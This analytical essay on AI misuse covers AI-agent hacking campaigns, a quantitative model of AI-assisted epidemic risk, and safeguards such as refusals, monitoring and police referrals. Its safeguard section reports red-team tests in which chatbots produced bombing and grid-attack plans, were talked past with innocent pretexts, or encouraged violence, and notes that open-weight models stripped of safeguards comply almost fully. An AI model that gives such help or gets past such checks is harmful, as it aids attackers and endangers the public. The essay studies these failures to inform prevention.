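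Fagerland put the cost of the hacker's campaign at about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. The agents failed at roughly eleven sites out of twelve, but this hardly mattered because an attempt cost about four dollars and a failure was unlikely to bring the police. Someone building a bomb can't risk failing that often. An agent can also complete a break-in by itself, whereas the novices in the laboratory trials had to carry out AI's advice themselves. A tool this unreliable could therefore increase cybercrime a lot while adding very little violence.

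These cases show that people of modest skill can break into companies with AI, but not how many do. Several became known only because hackers left their records exposed, and beginners are probably more common among careless hackers than among hackers in general. Security companies also gain from alarming their customers. Some other evidence points to skilled users. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels appear in a collection of exposed AI logs, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the study of those logs, describes some of the malicious code as very sophisticated. In a campaign that the research team Unit 42 investigated, AI found targets by itself, but the confirmed damage came from work the hacker did by hand.

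Anthropic attributes the best-known case, an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. That group presumably had skilled people already, so the case doesn't help settle what AI does for beginners.

### Was skill ever scarce?

Hughes and colleagues argue that chatbots changed so little because people who wanted to commit cybercrime could already buy the skill. In the 1980s and early 1990s, hackers mostly built their own tools. Then skilled people began to sell tools, and because buyers struggled to use them, a market for support developed. Eventually sellers made more money by running the tools for their customers. Criminologists call this cybercrime as a service. One group breaks into computers and sells the access, another rents out networks of hijacked machines, and a teenager can pay to have a website knocked offline without knowing how it is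 done.

If they are right, attackers could already buy the skills they lacked from plenty of sellers when AI arrived, which would have kept uplift small. The harder parts of the business are moving the money, dealing with customers and keeping everything running while companies and the police try to shut it down. Help with code does little for any of these. In that case, the forum results don't contradict opportunity theory, because the prediction assumed a shortage of skill that may not have existed.

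Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued belonging to a community of hackers as much as the knowledge they picked up there, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for such a community.

I find this account convincing for the chatbots of 2022 to 2025, but less so for agents. Services bought from criminals cost money, and a beginner has to trust the seller to deliver. Dupont and colleagues found that many of the AI tools sold for crime were of low value or outright scams. An agent from a reputable company is more dependable. Most of the services for sale are also standardized, whereas the agents Fagerland's hacker used typically spent about 23 hours looking for a way into each site they breached. Hiring a skilled person to do that would surely have cost more than $50.

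The account also gives little reassurance about violence. A lone attacker has no comparable market for working weapons made by experts, and if he tries to hire help, he risks meeting an undercover officer. AI could therefore matter more to him than to a cybercriminal when he lacks a skill that AI can supply.

### Signs that agents are replacing hired skill

Hughes and colleagues name two possible futures. In "vibercrime", beginners get help with coding but cybercrime otherwise changes little. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, one person with AI can do what used to take a whole criminal business. By the end of 2025, they had seen only faint signs of the second.

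If agents are replacing hired skill, the price of a break-in on criminal markets should fall, and sellers should lose their least skilled customers first. People who get caught should more often be newcomers with no forum history and no partners. Unskilled intruders should start getting into well-defended networks, which Amazon's intruder couldn't do. A growing trade in ready-made AI agents for crime would be another sign, though its absence would mean less if ordinary commercial agents are good enough.

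A rise in break-ins wouldn't by itself show that AI had brought in new criminals, because experienced hackers can also use agents to attack more targets. The difference hardly matters to victims, but testing the prediction about skill would require researchers to count offenders as well as offences. They would also need better figures on harm than public reporting websites provide. Insurers' and banks' records of losses would be a good start, especially if researchers compared crimes that agents can carry out with frauds that still require someone to show up in person.

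## How does the number of willing people change an estimate of AI risk?

No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so researchers can't count offenders as they could in cybercrime. To work out how much AI adds to the risk, they have to estimate how many people could cause an epidemic and how many of those would try. Righetti attempts this in his GovAI report with a longer version of the product model. His figures cover people acting alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from an organisation or a state. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

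### Six factors

The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people with the means × share who succeed in a laboratory × share who succeed in practice × share who try that year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

| Factor | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | People with a given education who could pay for the equipment | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
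| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert surveys, error rates in other technical work |
| Practical success | Share of those who could also get materials, set up a laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus | Records of past plots, heists and assassination attempts; a survey |
| Intent rate | Share who would spend at least a month on such a weapon in a given year | Past plots, other rare crimes, extremist beliefs, a survey |
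| Escalation | Chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people | Mostly private conversations with experts |
| Deaths | Average toll of an epidemic that does take off | History of natural epidemics |

Laboratory success reflects capability, the intent rate reflects motivation, and practical success reflects both capability and opportunity. The report's summary table labels practical success as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculations use it as the share who would not be.

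Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience, for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and for everyone else who could afford the equipment.

### The estimate with and without AI

The model estimates that, without AI help, about 89,000 people worldwide could in practice make a dangerous virus (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000). Hardly any of them would want to, so the chance of an epidemic in a given year is about 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%).

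In the hypothetical AI scenario, a randomised trial has shown that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus within three months. AI also helps them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Nobody has yet added safeguards in response. The number of able people rises to about 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million), and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

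The last two rows of this table are calculated from the rounded inputs above them. Arrows show the change from the baseline to the AI scenario.

| | Biologists with a PhD | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent rate, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
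| Able people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Share of the total risk | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

Multiplying the rounded inputs doesn't exactly reproduce the published results. It gives 124,000 able people without AI instead of 89,000, and epidemic risks of 0.16% and 1.14%. The results differ because Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each factor from a range of values, and reported the medians.

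The gap is wider for deaths. He reports medians of about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, but the rounded inputs give roughly twice as many. The average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people, a figure raised by a few enormous epidemics that would barely affect a median. A decision-maker who cares about expected deaths would normally want the mean, which is about four times the reported median if the simulated results are roughly lognormal, as most of the inputs are.

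In the AI scenario, the number of able people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Biologists account for most of the risk without AI, and their success rate only doubles with it. Most of the newly able people come from groups that the model treats as much less willing.

Righetti also doubles the intent rate for everyone except the biologists, reasoning that more people will try something if they know it has become easier. Without the doubling, the rounded inputs give a risk of 0.69% in the AI scenario instead of 1.14%, so almost half of the estimated increase from AI depends on a guess about how motivation responds to capability. The guess is reasonable, but he has no direct evidence for its size. One of his reviewers also considered raising the intent rate but decided that doing so was too speculative.

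### How long people keep trying

The perseverance rate, the share of people who keep working on a plot for at least a given time, affects the model through laboratory success. Righetti starts with people who put in at least a month. He estimates that 32% of them would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. These figures lie close to a simple curve:

share still willing after T months ≈ 1/T

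The evidence for the curve is thin but fairly consistent. Rose Hadshar, who did much of this analysis for Righetti, judged that of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 46% lasted at least three months and 23% at least a year. Among 14 plots by lone actors after September 2001, mostly with explosives, the figures were 67% and 7%. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so some of the plotters would have gone on for longer. But people who gave up after five weeks mostly left no record, so the samples probably miss many short attempts. Righetti also checked the curve against ordinary perseverance. In one study, about half of the people who made New Year's resolutions reported still keeping them after six months.

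The curve matters because AI can save time. If AI cut a task from twelve months to three, Righetti's curve implies that the share of starters willing to finish it would quadruple, from 8% to 32%, though he doesn't work through this case himself. Given his uncertainty about how steep the curve is, the increase could be anywhere from twofold to almost ninefold.

He gives a smaller example with invented numbers. Ten people are each willing to spend a month on a weapon, but only two of them are willing to spend three months. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months raise the chance to 50%. On average, 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets them fit three months' work into one, all ten have a 50% chance, and an average of five succeed.

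A small saving of time would have much less effect. In the survey answers that Righetti used, 63% of the science graduates' predicted successes came from the few people willing to work for at least a year. Most people would drop out within six months, so AI would add many new attackers only if it made success likely within that time.

The AI scenario may not account for this. It raises the science graduates' success rate by the full ten percentage points found in the imagined trial, whose participants have three months, a budget and a financial reward for succeeding. If only about a third of real plotters last three months, and the others gain nothing, the average gain is nearer three points. With the rounded inputs, the risk is then about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. That is probably a little too low, since people who carried on beyond three months would gain more than ten points.

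### How many people would try

Righetti had no direct count of people who want to cause an epidemic, so he compared them with people who do other rare things.

| Comparison | Per million people a year | How he treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates in known plots with biological agents other than toxins | 0.01 | Close to a best guess |
| Plots to kill a US president | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix | Close to a best guess |
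| Public mass shootings in the United States | 0.015 | Far too high |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, among pilots | 0.3 | Far too high |
| People with relevant extreme beliefs × share who act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Probably too low |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Probably too high |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. The survey's upper end is hard to believe, and Righetti suspects that some people misread the question. The estimate from beliefs is also weak, because it uses the size of online forums to guess how many people hold views that could justify an epidemic, and it leaves out anyone who would act for personal reasons.

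The two figures for presidential assassination plots come from the same 32 cases. The appendix spreads them over the American adult population since the Second World War and gives a rate of one plot per 400 million adults a year. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million, apparently by mistake, which makes the rate look more than thirty times too high.

This may help explain a larger discrepancy in the report. The appendix estimates that about one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year, or 0.001 per million. The main text uses 0.03 per million for science graduates, which is thirty times as high and outside the appendix's 90% interval. It is also twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, although Righetti writes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than those shootings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shootings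 were all carried out, whereas anyone who works on a virus for a month counts as trying. Even so, the main text's rate looks high given his own evidence.

The choice between these two rates changes the conclusion. If the rate is 0.001 per million for everyone except the biologists, and doubles in the AI scenario as before, the estimate from the rounded inputs rises from 0.12% to 0.28% instead of from 0.16% to 1.14%. Biologists with a PhD account for three quarters of that smaller rise. AI help for novices would then matter much less than AI help for experts, regardless of what the laboratory trials found.

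The main argument for a higher rate is that many attempts leave no public record. At 0.03 per million a year, 20 million science graduates would make about 18 attempts in thirty years. Righetti counts roughly two known cases in that period of people with such a degree who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, so his rate implies about eight unknown attempts for each known one. That ratio is possible. Public records include about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. They may have seen cases that the public hasn't, though he could not check their figure.

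Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is reassuring, but it can't prove that the intent rate is negligible. If 150,000 biologists with the right skills had gone thirty years without attempting to make an epidemic weapon, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7 per million a year, at 95% confidence. At Righetti's estimate of 0.3 per million, the same group would make only one attempt every 22 years on average. So the biologists' record rules out most of the survey's range for them, 1 to 100 per million, but not Righetti's own figure.

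### Who the willing people are

The model applies one average intent rate to each educational group, but willing people may differ from the rest of their group. Righetti assumes that biologists with a PhD are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, partly because they know such weapons are possible and have more hope of success. Four of his reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, for example because they have better careers, and two thought they were more likely to.

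If biologists were no more willing than other science graduates, the risk without AI would fall to about a third of the model's figure, but the risk with AI would barely change, so AI would multiply the risk by 17 instead of 7. This scenario is close to Karnofsky's suggestion that skill and motive hardly overlap.

Practical success raises a similar problem. Someone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more patient and careful than most would-be attackers, so he should also be better at staying out of trouble. Several reviewers made this point, and Righetti adjusted his estimate for it by judgement. One reviewer objected that the two kinds of success are too intertwined to estimate separately. Righetti also puts practical success for people without a PhD at 50% in his text but uses 26% in his tables. With 50%, the rounded inputs give a risk of about 2% in the AI scenario.

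### Waves of attacks and easier weapons

A constant yearly rate also leaves out the fact that attackers copy one another. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. If interest in epidemic weapons also tripled, the yearly risk would rise by about 0.3 percentage points without AI, but by more than two points in the AI scenario, because many more of the newly interested people would be able to act.

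It is hard to predict what would set off such a wave. Heavy news coverage of a dangerous new virus might do it, but COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. One reviewer expected the memory of the pandemic to put people off such weapons.

Righetti suggests that so few would persevere partly because somebody who gets stuck can turn to explosives. The model covers only deaths from an epidemic, so it leaves out those from such switching and any other harm these people might do. But the omission makes little difference to the expected toll. At the rounded inputs, one person's attempt to start an epidemic causes about 1,500 deaths on average without AI and 5,400 with it, almost all of them from the tiny chance that it succeeds. Shootings by European lone actors killed an average of between six and seven people each. Easier weapons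 therefore affect the expected toll mainly by reducing the number of people who try to make a virus and keep trying.

If AI made the virus look easier than a gun, some people who would otherwise have chosen the gun might choose the virus. Past plots can't show how many would, because the virus has never been the easier option. Righetti's doubled intent rate is in effect a guess about these people too.

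### What other forecasters think

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) to put their own numbers into the model. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% in the AI scenario, compared with his 0.15% and 1.0%. The 90% intervals were 0.01% to 1% without AI and 0.1% to 3.3% in the AI scenario.

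The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before they gave their own, which probably pulled their answers towards his. He acknowledges this trade-off. The medians also hide a good deal of disagreement. For some factors, one person's 90% interval didn't overlap with another's.

In a larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, without having seen his numbers. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This was already a realistic prospect then, since Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert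 virologists on such a test in the spring of 2025.

These figures measure something different from Righetti's. According to a memo on the survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question was about 2028 and covered any epidemic caused by humans. That includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states or large groups, which should make the estimate higher than his. But the threshold of 100,000 deaths is ten times his, which should make it lower. The two estimates aren't independent, because he used answers from the same survey for several of his factors. In both, the risk rises roughly five to seven times. This agreement shows that informed people find such a rise plausible, but it is weak evidence that the rise is real.

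The institute has since compared part of its forecasts with results. After Active Site's trial found almost no uplift, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters again about a large outbreak in 2028, and most lowered their estimates slightly. A small change makes sense because the forecast concerned models three years newer than those tested, and the trial held motivation fixed. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts, but nobody can yet check either group's judgement of intent this way.

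### Which number changes the answer most

Doubling any factor for every group doubles the result, as in the simpler product model, so a factor's importance depends on how far it could plausibly be from its best guess. This table gives Righetti's figures for science graduates without AI.

| Factor | Best guess | 90% interval | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 20 million | 10 to 40 million | 4 |
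| Laboratory success | 1% | 0.1% to 4% | 40 |
| Practical success | 26% | 10% to 70% | 7 |
| Intent rate, per million a year | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 |
| Escalation | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 |

The number of deaths in an epidemic doesn't affect how likely one is, so the intent rate is the most important unknown in estimating that likelihood, followed by laboratory success. The gap in importance between the two widens in the AI scenario because it assumes a fixed laboratory success rate of 11% for science graduates.

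If the true rate of intent were ten times lower for every group, the risk would fall to about 0.015% without AI and 0.1% with it, but AI would still multiply it by seven. We can therefore learn a good deal about whether AI makes an epidemic several times more likely without knowing how many people are willing, but we need to know that to estimate how many lives a safeguard would save.

Capability and willingness also increase each other's effect on expected deaths. Righetti found that expected deaths were below 10,000 a year when only science graduates' laboratory success was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their intent rate was raised to one per million. With both raised, expected deaths were above 100,000. An argument that few people are willing, or that few are able, is therefore much less reassuring if AI can change both at once.

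Models of cybercrime face the same difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. In these models, AI increased the risk through all four factors, and none dominated. When nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the models, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success. One reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about how many new criminals AI will attract has no such limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

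Cybercrime researchers can at least improve those guesses as new cases come in. For epidemics, laboratory trals can narrow the range for laboratory success, and tests of how well suppliers check their customers can do the same for practical success. Righetti expects intent to be harder to estimate, though he thinks government agencies could estimate it better using private information. A count of the people they have stopped or watched give up, even without names or details, would show whether there are about eight unknown attempts for each known one.

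## Which safeguards against AI misuse does the evidence support?

Safeguards can make attacks harder even without a reliable estimate of how many people are willing to attack. Every attack takes a series of steps, and a safeguard can obstruct one of them whoever the attacker is. In 1994 Derek Cornish, who had developed the rational choice perspective with Ronald Clarke, proposed writing out the steps of a crime, from preparation to aftermath, as a "crime script". He borrowed the word "script" from cognitive psychologists, who used it for familiar sequences such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Cornish wanted to show people who work on prevention that they could intervene at many points besides the crime itself.

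The British government's AI Security Institute is doing something similar for AI, though without using Cornish's term. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the institute's search for the "critical stages" at which AI could make a crime more likely to succeed.

A general script for an attack by one person might look like this:

| Step | What the attacker does | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
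| Deciding | Comes to see violence as acceptable | Relatives and friends, chatbots that end or redirect a conversation |
| Planning | Chooses a method and a target, learns what he needs | Refusals, filters, verified access, monitoring, reports to the police |
| Getting materials | Buys, borrows or steals them | Licences, checks by sellers, DNA synthesis screening |
| Building and practising | Turns advice and materials into something that works | Refusals, people nearby who notice |
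| Attacking | Goes to the target | Guards, barriers, police |
| Aftermath | Escapes, gives himself up or dies, and becomes known | Less detail about the attack for others to copy |

A knife attack involves far fewer steps than a bomb plot, because the attacker already owns the weapon and has nothing to build. That leaves fewer chances to interrupt it.

Refusals, filters and verified access increase the effort an attack takes, while monitoring and reports to the police increase the risk to the attacker. Controls on materials also increase the effort, and unlike the other safeguards, they work no matter where the attacker got advice.

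### Making help harder to get

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run filters, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block some of them. Under verified access, a company gives fuller help on a sensitive subject only to people who have shown who they are and why they need it. Verified access increases an attacker's risk as well as his effort, since he would have to give his name. It wouldn't stop an insider such as Bruce Ivins, who would have passed such a check.

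Most of these measures are company policy. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. People can still discuss violence for historical or educational reasons, but without operational detail. OpenAI has offered verified access to security professionals since February 2026. In October it announced stricter limits for teenagers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons from them even when the question seems harmless.

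Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specifically require the models to refuse harmful requests.

### How well refusals hold

Testers have had little trouble getting popular chatbots to help with an attack. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that two of them produced plans for a bombing and two for an attack on the electricity grid. Every platform refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with widely known techniques.

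The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, had worked with CNN a few months earlier to test ten chatbots. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations or synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the researchers put racist and antisemitic cues in their questions, so the chatbots had some reason to be suspicious.

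The widest comparison of models is a self-funded benchmark by the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). It used single questions and did not test whether persistent prompting would change a model's answers.

| Test | When | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | November to December 2025 | 10 chatbots, 18 scenarios | Practical help in about 75% of responses, discouragement in 12% |
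| GAO | Spring 2026 | 4 chatbots, persistent investigators | A plan from each in under 12 hours |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Published July 2026 | 27 models, almost 2,500 questions | 57% full refusals, "usable uplift" in about a third of responses |

Products differed widely from the average. In the CCDH test, Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, while two other chatbots helped in 97% and 100% of theirs. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, encouraged violence seven times. This is a different failure from giving away information, because encouragement could make a user more willing to attack.

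Tech Against Terrorism found that models' compliance with the same technical requests rose from 17% to 42% when testers gave a more innocent purpose. Models can't check a user's stated purpose, which is the main argument for verified access.

The companies mostly answered that they had improved their models since the tests. Google said this about both the GAO and CCDH results, and OpenAI said it about the CCDH results. Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also promised to keep improving. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the GAO's findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The point about newer models is fair, but companies can make it about almost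 any test, because results take months to publish. Senator Maggie Hassan, who commissioned the GAO's work, plans hearings on AI risks in January.

### Why a helpful answer isn't the same as uplift

These tests measure compliance, or how often a model gives users what they ask for, rather than uplift. For example, when CCDH's researchers asked about school violence, ChatGPT offered maps of a campus. This counts as help, but a pupil who walks around the school every day would learn nothing from them.

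In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it, even though the safety classifiers were off.

The GAO acknowledges that the information its investigators obtained "wasn't new", but argues that AI turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The GAO describes no second team that planned the same attacks without AI, so its estimate of the time saved is a judgement. The investigators were also professionals, and the GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

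The plans also had mistakes. Mascaro reports that one had roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls. An attacker who visited the site could have corrected these errors, as the investigators did. A mistake in building a bomb, which is where many plots fail, would have been much harder for him to correct. The investigators checked whether the bomb plans were feasible, but not whether a novice could carry them out.

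Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark comes closer to measuring uplift, since its graders asked whether each answer went beyond what a web search would easily turn up. About 43% of the responses were not full refusals, but the graders found only about a third of all responses useful, so roughly one response in ten gave the user something without helping him much. The grades are still opinions about text, and nobody tried to act on the answers. The organisation's tracker also links AI to more than 30 public cases and more than 70 deaths, but these links don't show that the attackers needed AI.

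Compliance rates can also understate the danger. The benchmark covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list, and only in English. A real plotter can ask again after a refusal, and may need only one useful answer.

The benchmark's results by subject are perhaps more informative than its average. Models refused about 80% of the questions on explosives but only about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of guns. Weak refusals on knives probably do little harm, because lack of skill isn't what makes knife attacks rare. Weak refusals on chemical weapons are more worrying because those weapons take skill. So are weak refusals on guns, which caused nearly all the deaths from lone-actor attacks in Europe, so help in obtaining them could matter a great deal where they are hard to get.

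### Switching to a model that doesn't refuse

A person refused by one chatbot can try another, so protection depends less on the average model than on the least safeguarded one he can easily reach. If that model is a commercial product, its owner can still strengthen its safeguards or close his account. Open-weight models are harder to control because people can run them offline and remove their safeguards, and the original developers can't recall the altered copies. Tech Against Terrorism tested two models altered in this way, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

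Not every open model is permissive when it is released. Falcon3, whose weights are public, ranked among the safest in the benchmark, alongside Claude. But a good score at release offers little protection if somebody can remove the safeguards afterwards. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, proposes controls on how open models are evaluated and distributed rather than a ban. His organisation also wants governments to track the circulation of altered copies. That might make such copies harder to find, but it couldn't delete the ones people have already saved.

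When such substitutes exist, the value of refusals depends on who switches. The British gas case suggests that a small obstacle can stop people with a strong motive, and finding and running an altered model takes more effort than typing into a familiar app. Many people who ask a chatbot about attacks are probably half-hearted, and a refusal may be the first objection they have met. But those who make the extra effort are also the most likely to go through with an attack.

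Refusals can stop most of the people who seek help with an attack but prevent a much smaller share of attacks. In an example with invented figures, 100 people ask an AI for help with a bomb. Ninety are weakly committed, and each has a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack if he gets help. The other ten are determined, and each has a 5% chance. Without refusals, we should expect 0.09 attacks from the first group and 0.5 from the second. If refusals deter all ninety but the ten find equally good advice elsewhere, the refusals stop 90% of the people but only about 15% of the expected attacks.

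But the advice they find elsewhere may be worse. If it lowers the determined people's chance from 5% to 4%, it prevents a further 17% of the attacks, slightly more than deterring the other ninety did. So refusals can help against determined people who switch, as long as the best models without safeguards are clearly weaker than the best models with them. This benefit disappears if altered open models become good enough for the task, even if the newest commercial models are far better by then.

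### AI companies as place managers

A refusal deals with one request, but a company can also notice what a user has been asking over several weeks. In this respect it resembles one of John Eck's place managers, such as a doorman or a landlord. Tamara Madensen, a criminologist who worked with Eck, divided place managers' work into organising the space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. AI companies do all four when they design a chatbot, write its usage policy, ban accounts and sell subscriptions.

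The comparison helps to explain why companies may do too little. A bar loses money when it turns away aggressive customers, and a companion chatbot that argues with its users may lose them too. An AI company also has less information than a doorman, who can recognise a man he threw out last week and see whether a customer is drunk or joking. The company has only the text, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker was able to return by opening a second account.

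Place managers prevent crime partly because courts, regulators, insurers and others give them a reason to. In 2010 Rana Sampson, Eck and Jessica Dunham called these parties "super controllers". Until recently, few super controllers gave AI companies a reason to prevent violence by their users, and the companies largely decided for themselves when to call the police.

### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

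Gizmodo reported that under OpenAI's earlier policy, staff reviewed conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others and could report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI applied a standard of this kind in June 2025, when it banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker without reporting her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government 16 days after the shooting to explain what had changed.

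According to the letter, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. It can report an account even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help staff assess difficult cases. OpenAI would report the same account today under these criteria. But O'Leary writes that the work with experts began "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to have come before the shooting. Looser criteria can't help with an account that staff have already reviewed and closed, unless somebody reviews it again.

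After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags. In the system it described in April, software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

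*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the first figures. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many led to an arrest, which countries they went to or how many it had made before. We therefore can't tell whether the new criteria increased referrals or prevented any attacks.

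OpenAI's post linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, Brazilian police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's questions without ChatGPT's replies, which could change how the questions read. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the jailing of an innocent man.

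OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 for every violence referral at the later quarterly rate. One reason for the gap is that software can match an image against known material, while a violence referral requires predicting what somebody will do.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular measurements. The most useful ones would be the share of referrals that police found serious and the number of attacks by people whom staff had reviewed but not referred.

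Canada may soon require some of this. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that a chatbot would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to hurt others and direct that user to a service staffed by people. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would also have to disclose how often they notify the police, which would provide the baseline that OpenAI's figure lacks.

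The bill was still in committee at the start of December. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 31 of them to a Commission that doesn't exist yet. The courts may settle some questions first. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. However, *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that nobody has applied such a duty to an AI company before.

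### A hundred false alarms for every planner

Any system that looks for rare people among a great many users will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack (the figures are again invented). An extraordinarily good detector might flag 99% of the planners and wrongly flag only 0.01% of everyone else.

true flags = 1,000 × 99% = 990

false flags = 999,999,000 × 0.01% ≈ 100,000

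Only about one flagged person in a hundred is planning anything. Finding the ten planners the software misses would barely change this, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. Even if the software raised a tenth as many false alarms, they would outnumber the planners by ten to one. For half of the flags to be right, it could flag only about one innocent user in a million.

Human reviewers can improve the odds. Suppose they pass on 90% of the real planners and just 1% of the false alarms:

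| | Planners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by software | 990 | About 100,000 |
| Reported to the police after review | 891 | About 1,000 |

The police would then hear about roughly 1,900 people, of whom a little under half were planning an attack. That many false reports might be acceptable if officers made careful enquiries, but not if they arrested everyone reported.

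The detection rate in this example is also far too high. Some planners never mention their plans to a chatbot, and others use a model that nobody monitors. Only about a third of the lone actors Schuurman and colleagues studied had told anyone they wanted to attack. If planners were no more open with a chatbot, the software could find at most about 330 of them, and it would still raise 100,000 false alarms.

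The example is too pessimistic in counting everyone who isn't planning an attack as a false alarm. Some of these people will be planning to hurt a partner or a child, and others will be suicidal. Such people are far more common than would-be mass killers, so a larger share of flags than the example suggests would point to someone who needs attention. This is a reason to send help as well as, or instead of, the police.

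### What false alarms cost

Since most flags are wrong, the first response to a flag should do little harm if the flag is mistaken. Some of OpenAI's October measures fit this description. Reuters reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake will annoy her, but sending police to her home by mistake could frighten her family or put her in danger.

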